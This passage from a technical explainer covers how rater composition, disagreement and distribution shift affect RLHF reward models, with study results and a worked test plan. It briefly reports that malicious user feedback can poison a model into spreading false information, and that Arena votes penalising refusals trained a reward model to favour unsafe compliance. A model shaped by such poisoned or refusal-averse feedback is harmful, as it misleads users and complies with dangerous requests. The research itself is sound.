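To see how this could affect the models, they trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback based on US survey answers. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties disagree.

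| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% |

The researchers repeated the experiment five times for each model, and the differences leaned in the expected political direction every time. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, but it is unclear how much, because they did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. The 90–10 split was a stress test. With weaker training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3–4% of questions.

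In a test with an even smaller model, increasing feedback from 10 to 50 simulated users per question raised disagreement from 21% to 33%. Replacing each copy's own audience with a sample of the general population cut disagreement from 32% to 4%. A company whose users lean one way would have to get such general-population ratings from people outside its user base.

People can also distort feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small volume of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone.

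### Jokes, refusals and relabelling

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared what people reward in seven datasets, including volunteers' votes and paid ratings. Their method looks for patterns without a list of qualities chosen in advance:

1. Convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
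2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four features out of a possible 32.
3. Have a language model put each feature into words, and check the descriptions on new pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Who judged | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
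| Reddit | Users voting on other people's comments | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 points |
| Arena | Visitors voting on answers to their own prompts | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Paid participants rating answers to their own prompts | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |

Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, but paid raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM marked them down. A developer who mixes these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory preferences. The datasets also had different prompts, responses and instructions, so this comparison can't establish that paying people changes their preferences.

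Arena users' votes against refusals were a safety problem. In the pairs where this pattern was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied. A small reward model trained on Arena votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in 1,000 of these pairs, the most they tried, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the test's other subjects. They did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

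Reversing those votes also changed Arena's ranking of finished models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Relabelling replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's. That is reasonable when the developer has a clear safety rule that the voters were never meant to set. On a contested political question, relabelling would erase the disagreement that the developer had asked people about.

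## Testing on new raters, topics and responses

Once a developer has chosen the raters, their weights and a rule for combining their answers, it still has to check that the reward model works beyond its training data. A useful test changes the raters, the topics or the responses one at a time.

| What is new | What to keep out of training | What to hold fixed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
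| Raters | Every judgement from the test raters | The topics and the source of the responses | Accuracy on each group's choices |
| Topics | Every prompt on the test topics | The rater pool and the source of the responses | Accuracy on each topic |
| Responses | Responses from later in training | The rater pool and the prompts | Accuracy on the new responses, and how often raters prefer the newer model |

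The test prompts should be new in all three cases. If a prompt also appears in the training data, the reward model may already have learned what other people chose.

### How high can accuracy go?

When raters disagree, no reward model can predict every choice. If a share p of people prefer response A, the best prediction for an unknown rater is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), though a model that adapts to each user's own choices can do better. Two randomly chosen people agree less often, with probability p² + (1 − p)². For a pair of responses that splits people 80 to 20, the best prediction is right 80% of the time but two people agree only 68% of the time, so a reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree.

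InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurately any model could predict an individual rater's choices. The limit would be 84% if the raters had split in the same proportion on every comparison, and 72.6% if they had been unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. The actual limit is somewhere between the two.

Ceilings are easy to miscalculate. *TASTE* (2026), which covers designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and reports a ceiling of 0.741. The paper describes this as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by that formula, but 0.5 if each were compared with the majority of the other four and ties counted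 as half.

Accuracy doesn't detect composition bias that changes the split without changing the winner, so a developer should also compare the predicted share of people choosing a response with the actual share. Measuring the actual share precisely for a single pair takes many raters. If the true share is p, the share measured from m independent raters has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out for preference data. For a 60–40 split, ten raters give a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of 5 points takes about 370 raters. It is usually cheaper to average the gap between predicted and measured shares over many pairs that differ in the same way, such as those in which only one response contains a joke.

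### What InstructGPT's tests showed

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on new raters in two ways. One was the five-fold test described earlier, which left out about eight raters at a time. Accuracy was 69.6% for the raters left out and 72.4% for the rest.

For the other test, the team hired a separate group of raters, who had not taken the screening test, to compare the finished models' answers. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, but this figure can't be treated as an upper limit on scores in the five-fold test, because that test used different people.

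These results are reassuring only about similar raters, not about the public, because all the raters came from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, and the prompts were mostly in English. The comparison with GPT-3 was also too one-sided to reveal many differences in taste, as the training raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85% of the time. When one model is that much better, people with quite different preferences can still choose the same one.

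Ouyang and colleagues tested new prompts more carefully, splitting the data by customer so that no test prompts came from customers whose prompts were in the training data. They also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed. But all of these prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the tests can't show how the model would handle prompts from people who had never used the company's products.

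### Leaving out a whole group

A harder test is to train the reward model without raters from one country, age group or recruitment source, then test it on raters from that group. HUMAINE's results suggest that age would be a good first choice.

A model's low score on a group left out of its training data doesn't prove that the omission caused the low score, because some groups' choices are harder to predict regardless of who supplied the training data. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes classifiers trained on one demographic group's fairness judgements at a time and tested on the other groups, with 20 random splits of the data. Judgements by women, White people, people over 38 and political independents appeared easier to predict, possibly regardless of which group's judgements the classifier was trained on.

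The developer therefore needs to train a second reward model that includes the group, using the same total number of comparisons. The quantity of interest is

inclusion gain = accuracy on the group's new raters when training included the group − accuracy when it did not

It should also repeat the exercise with random sets of raters, as in the earlier comparison of younger and older raters, to measure how much accuracy varies by chance.

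*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to this one. The researchers tested a general reward model from the OpenAssistant project on PRISM participants in seven countries. They then trained a copy on 85% of the participants from each country and tested it on the other 15%.

| Country | General reward model | After training on that country's participants | Change |
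|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | +9.3 points |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | +5.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | +6.0 |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | +0.3 |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | +3.2 |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | +2.9 |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | −2.3 |

The general model did little better than chance in Mexico, and local data helped there more than anywhere else. However, training on Mexican participants also gave the model its first examples of PRISM's prompts, short answers and rating scale. To separate the effect of the country from the effect of seeing PRISM data, the researchers needed to train another copy on the same number of comparisons from PRISM participants in other countries. The test groups were also small. PRISM has 129 participants from Australia and New Zealand combined, and 15% of that is about 19 people.

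Oh and colleagues also separately examined comparisons where a country's participants had disagreed with the general reward model. After ordinary training on that country's data, the reward models predicted 27% of these choices on average. Training only on such disagreements raised this to 63%, but accuracy on all comparisons fell to 47%, worse than guessing. A model can score well on a test made up only of disagreements by contradicting the general reward model, even where the participants made mistakes. Such a test can supplement a test on all of a group's comparisons but shouldn't replace it.

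### Moving to another preference dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied weak supervisors by training reward models on one preference dataset and testing them on others of the same broad type, such as helpfulness. A small model learned from half of a dataset's original labels, then labelled the other half to train a larger model. Researchers use this arrangement to imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

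The table shows the accuracy of the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

| Training labels | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model's labels for HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| HelpSteer3's original labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
| The original labels of the dataset in the test | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

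The 21-point fall from 75.7% to 54.4% overstates the loss from changing datasets, because even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% on that dataset. A fairer estimate of the loss is 18.2 points. Of this, 11.7 points remained when the model learned from HelpSteer3's original labels, and the small model's labels added the other 6.6.

This was an unusually bad case. Across all 24 moves between datasets, changing dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points, and using the small model's labels lowered them by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. Better labels from the same source would have recovered less than half of the average loss.

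ANCHOR made the smallest addition, 0.2 points. It penalises the larger model when its internal representations drift far from their starting point. With Llama, it raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%. With Qwen models, it gave 56.8%, below the small model's 59.4%. Keeping the model close to its starting point can preserve useful knowledge, but it can't supply preferences missing from the training data.

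The results don't show how much of the loss came from new topics, because the datasets also differed in response length and in who labelled them. The average preferred response was 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people rated each HelpSteer3 comparison on a scale, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, responses, instructions and raters' preferences may all have changed at once.

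To test new topics alone, a developer could remove every medical prompt from one dataset, train on the rest and test on the medical prompts. As with missing raters, the test would need a second model trained on the same number of comparisons with medicine included. The developer should remove whole topics, since a random split would leave similar questions in both the training and test sets.

The finished language model needs its own test. *PLURAL* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on synthetic preferences about values, then testing it with a separate cultural framework. The test has 100 prompts for each of nine dimensions, such as whether employees should get equal or merit-based bonuses. The model writes open-ended answers, so it can't do well just by picking the better of two responses.

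### Coverage of the comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues propose a measure that helps explain which datasets transfer well. They call it connectivity, but it describes how well the training comparisons cover the differences between responses that matter in the test. For two possible scoring functions f and g, calculate

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training pairs) / (average variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt)

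Coverage is the lowest value of this ratio over all pairs of scoring functions that the reward model could learn. If two functions give the same score gaps in training but different scores in the test, the training data can't show which is right, and coverage is zero.

Suppose f and g are identical except that f adds 2 points to any response that cites a source. If exactly one of the two responses cites a source in 1% of training pairs, the top of the ratio is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. If half the test responses to each prompt cite a source, the bottom is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the ratio is 0.04. If exactly one response cited a source in half the training pairs, the ratio would be 2.

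Pukdee and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in the learned score gaps, and this limit is inversely proportional to the coverage. If citations were the worst-covered difference, moving from the first dataset to the second would divide the limit by 50, though the actual error might fall by much less.

To test the idea, they trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, using the same fixed representations from Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested all four models on UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model. In the table, "margin" is the typical size of the learned score gaps.

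| Training dataset | Coverage (× 10⁻⁴) | Margin | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP, which is built from Reddit votes, transferred better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which both have a large share of safety comparisons, even though SHP's margins were smaller. Coverage is a plausible reason, but it doesn't explain the full ranking. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the coverage, and UltraFeedback performed best with less coverage than SHP. UltraFeedback's larger margins may explain its advantage, because a moderate error is less likely to reverse a large score gap. It may also have benefited from being the only dataset tested on its own kind of prompt and response.

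Four datasets are too few to establish how well coverage predicts transfer. In simulations with a known correct score, accuracy was reliably poor when coverage was low, but high coverage didn't guarantee good accuracy.

The measure depends only on which pairs raters see, so a developer could calculate it before paying anyone, then add pairs that vary in whatever the current set covers worst. But it can't detect missing raters, so a dataset could have excellent coverage and still record only one country's preferences.

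### Changing the raters and nothing else

When a model fails to transfer from one dataset to another, it is risky to attribute the failure to the datasets' raters. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) shows why, using models that predict which of two pieces of humour people prefer.

| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% (ScaleAI), 51% (H.Arena) |
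| ScaleAI | 64% | 72% (Reddit), 66% (H.Arena) |
| H.Arena | 77% | 61% (Reddit), 61% (ScaleAI) |

The model trained on ScaleAI predicted Reddit's preferences better than those in its own dataset, so Reddit users must share some tastes in humour with the people behind the ScaleAI data. The model trained on Reddit did barely better than guessing on other datasets, perhaps because it relied on clues that work only on Reddit. The ScaleAI comparisons may also be harder to predict.

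Measuring the effect of new raters alone requires different people to judge the same items. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) trained a model on one sample of raters and applied it to about 507 people from another sample who had rated the same 2,345 artworks. Adjusting the model to each new person, using 50 of their ratings, improved its predictive score by 0.085. The improvement was 0.093 to 0.116 for models trained on smaller subsets of the second sample itself, so most of what the model had learned about how tastes in art vary carried over to new people. This may not hold for preferences between chatbot answers.

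Researchers could start with the Community Alignment dataset to run a similar test with language models. Many of its prompts have at least ten raters, so researchers can split the raters into groups while keeping the prompts the same. Zhang and colleagues also report that the median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes it easier to distinguish a person's lasting preferences from chance. The test would still have to use only raters who saw the same responses.

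### Responses that training produces

Raters usually judge responses from an early version of the language model, so the reward model has to extrapolate as training changes the responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even unlimited comparisons of the early responses wouldn't remove this problem. No reward model can match human judgement perfectly everywhere, so the one that fits the early responses best will generally not be the best one for later responses.

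They reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current model would be likely to produce:

weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (starting probability of A × starting probability of B)

If both responses are now ten times as likely as they were, the comparison counts 100 times as much. This weighting improved results on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels, but it can let a few comparisons dominate the training. The method also keeps the original raters' answers, so it can't correct composition bias. Ackermann and colleagues say that collecting new human comparisons would be a direct solution, but slow and expensive.

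Even a reward model that reproduces its raters' preferences perfectly can turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the rater pool prefers a reply with a joke to an equally good reply without one 55% of the time, but the target population does so only 40% of the time. The joke gets a score advantage of 0.20. If the model starts by joking in half its replies, training has these effects:

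| Training strength (β) | Replies with a joke | Pool raters who prefer the trained model to the original | Target population who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 51.2% | 47.7% |
| 20 | 98% | 52.4% | 45.2% |

If the developer asks only its usual raters, the model appears to improve slightly at every stage, even though new raters from the target population would show that it is getting worse.

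The win rates change much less than the behaviour. At β = 5, the developer would need about 3,600 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that the target population's win rate had fallen below 50%. The developer could detect the increase in jokes by counting them in about 65 replies from each version. Once it finds a trait that is becoming more common, it can ask new raters about that trait directly. The feature-finding method that Movva and colleagues used on preference datasets could suggest which traits to count.

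Shapira and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several replies can also amplify a trait. The choice depends on how the replies rank, so even a tiny score advantage can be decisive. Suppose 10% of replies contain a joke and the replies are otherwise equal. If a joke raises the score at all, the best of 16 replies will contain one 81% of the time. Real replies also differ in other ways, which weakens the effect.

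*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic compared a reward model's predictions with new human labels. Crowd workers compared versions of a model saved during training, and researchers converted their choices into Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses. These scores diverged from the ones the reward model had predicted. A significant part of the discrepancy arose because the predictions used held-out prompts, while the workers had conversations of their own. In such a test, the reward model should therefore score the same replies that people judge.

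Two panels of raters can then help to find the cause, one from the original rater pool and one from the target population. Neither includes anyone who labelled training data. If both panels like the new replies less than the reward model predicts, the model is probably misjudging those replies. If only the target population's panel does, the original pool's preferences probably differ from the target population's.

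### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for US adults and suspects that its rater pool has too few people aged 55 and over. It could test this as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several whole topics and 1,500 pairs of responses. Use new prompts for all of them, with some on familiar topics and some on the topics set aside.
2. Recruit 300 test raters from each of three age groups, 18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over. Find at least half of them through a source that supplied no training raters.
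3. Have each person judge 20 pairs. This gives 6,000 judgements per age group, or four per pair.
4. Train one reward model without anyone aged 55 or over and another with that group at its population share. Use the same training pairs and the same number of comparisons. Repeat the exercise with random sets of raters left out.
5. Calculate each model's accuracy for each age group, separately for familiar and new topics, and compare predicted shares with actual ones.
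6. Train a language model with each reward model, then have new raters from each age group compare its replies with those of the starting model.

The 6,000 judgements per group aren't independent. One person's answers resemble each other, and if the reward model picks the unpopular response in a pair, it will be wrong about most of the people who judge that pair. The design effect used earlier for repeated labels can include both:

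D = 1 + (judgements per rater − 1) × ρ(rater) + (judgements per pair − 1) × ρ(pair)

95% margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × D / number of judgements)

With illustrative correlations of 0.05 for raters and 0.30 for pairs, D is 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 = 2.85. At 65% accuracy, the margin is 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 if the developer wrongly treated every judgement as independent. If the developer recruited only 30 people from a group, and each of their 600 judgements concerned a different pair, the margin would be 5.3 points.

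The estimate of the inclusion gain is a little more precise because both reward models are tested on the same choices. If their predictions differ on 15% of judgements, the margin of error is about 1.7 points. With real data, the developer should check these figures by repeatedly resampling both raters and pairs.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test raters | Accuracy without raters aged 55 and over | Accuracy with them | Inclusion gain and 95% interval |
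|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 68.0% | 67.5% | −0.5 (−2.2 to +1.2) |
| 35–54 | 67.0% | 67.3% | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| 55 and over | 61.0% | 65.5% | +4.5 (+2.8 to +6.2) |

The average gain across the three groups is only 1.4 points, which hides the differences between them. *MixDPO* (2026) reports a real case of this. In tests of a small DPO-trained Llama model on the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, under-represented education groups tended to have smaller preference margins than the overall average in both. Those groups supplied few comparisons, so they hardly affected the average.

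The developer should decide in advance how large a gain would justify changing the pool. Here it might require the whole interval to be above 2 points and the gain to be larger than any from the random sets of raters. The invented result for people aged 55 and over meets the first condition. Other results would call for different changes:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
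| Including a group clearly raises accuracy for that group | The pool lacked its preferences | Recruit more people from the group |
| A group's accuracy is low with or without it in training | Its members disagree with one another, or the model can't learn their preferences from these pairs | Estimate the group's ceiling, then check the candidate responses |
| Accuracy falls for every group on a new topic | The training data lacks relevant prompts, responses or expertise | Collect comparisons on that topic, using specialists where needed |
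| Every group likes the trained model less than predicted | The reward model misjudges the new responses | Collect new comparisons on current responses |
| One group likes the trained model less than predicted | Training has amplified preferences that the group doesn't share | Recruit more of that group to judge current responses, then retrain |

An AI judge could make repeated tests cheaper, but it might share the bias that the developer is looking for. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test whether a judge can replace a human rater. They draw at least three human ratings of each item, replace one with the judge's rating and compare agreement before and after, repeating this over many random samples of items. By default, a judge tested with three ratings passes if there is good statistical evidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

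About 100 items were often enough for this test. Across 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. A judge can pass with a mixed group of raters while misrepresenting a minority of them, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing separately within each group when the aim is to represent different perspectives.

After changing the pool, the developer should repeat the test with new raters. If it keeps adjusting the pool to suit the same 900 test raters, the model's scores on them will no longer show how well it predicts other people's choices.
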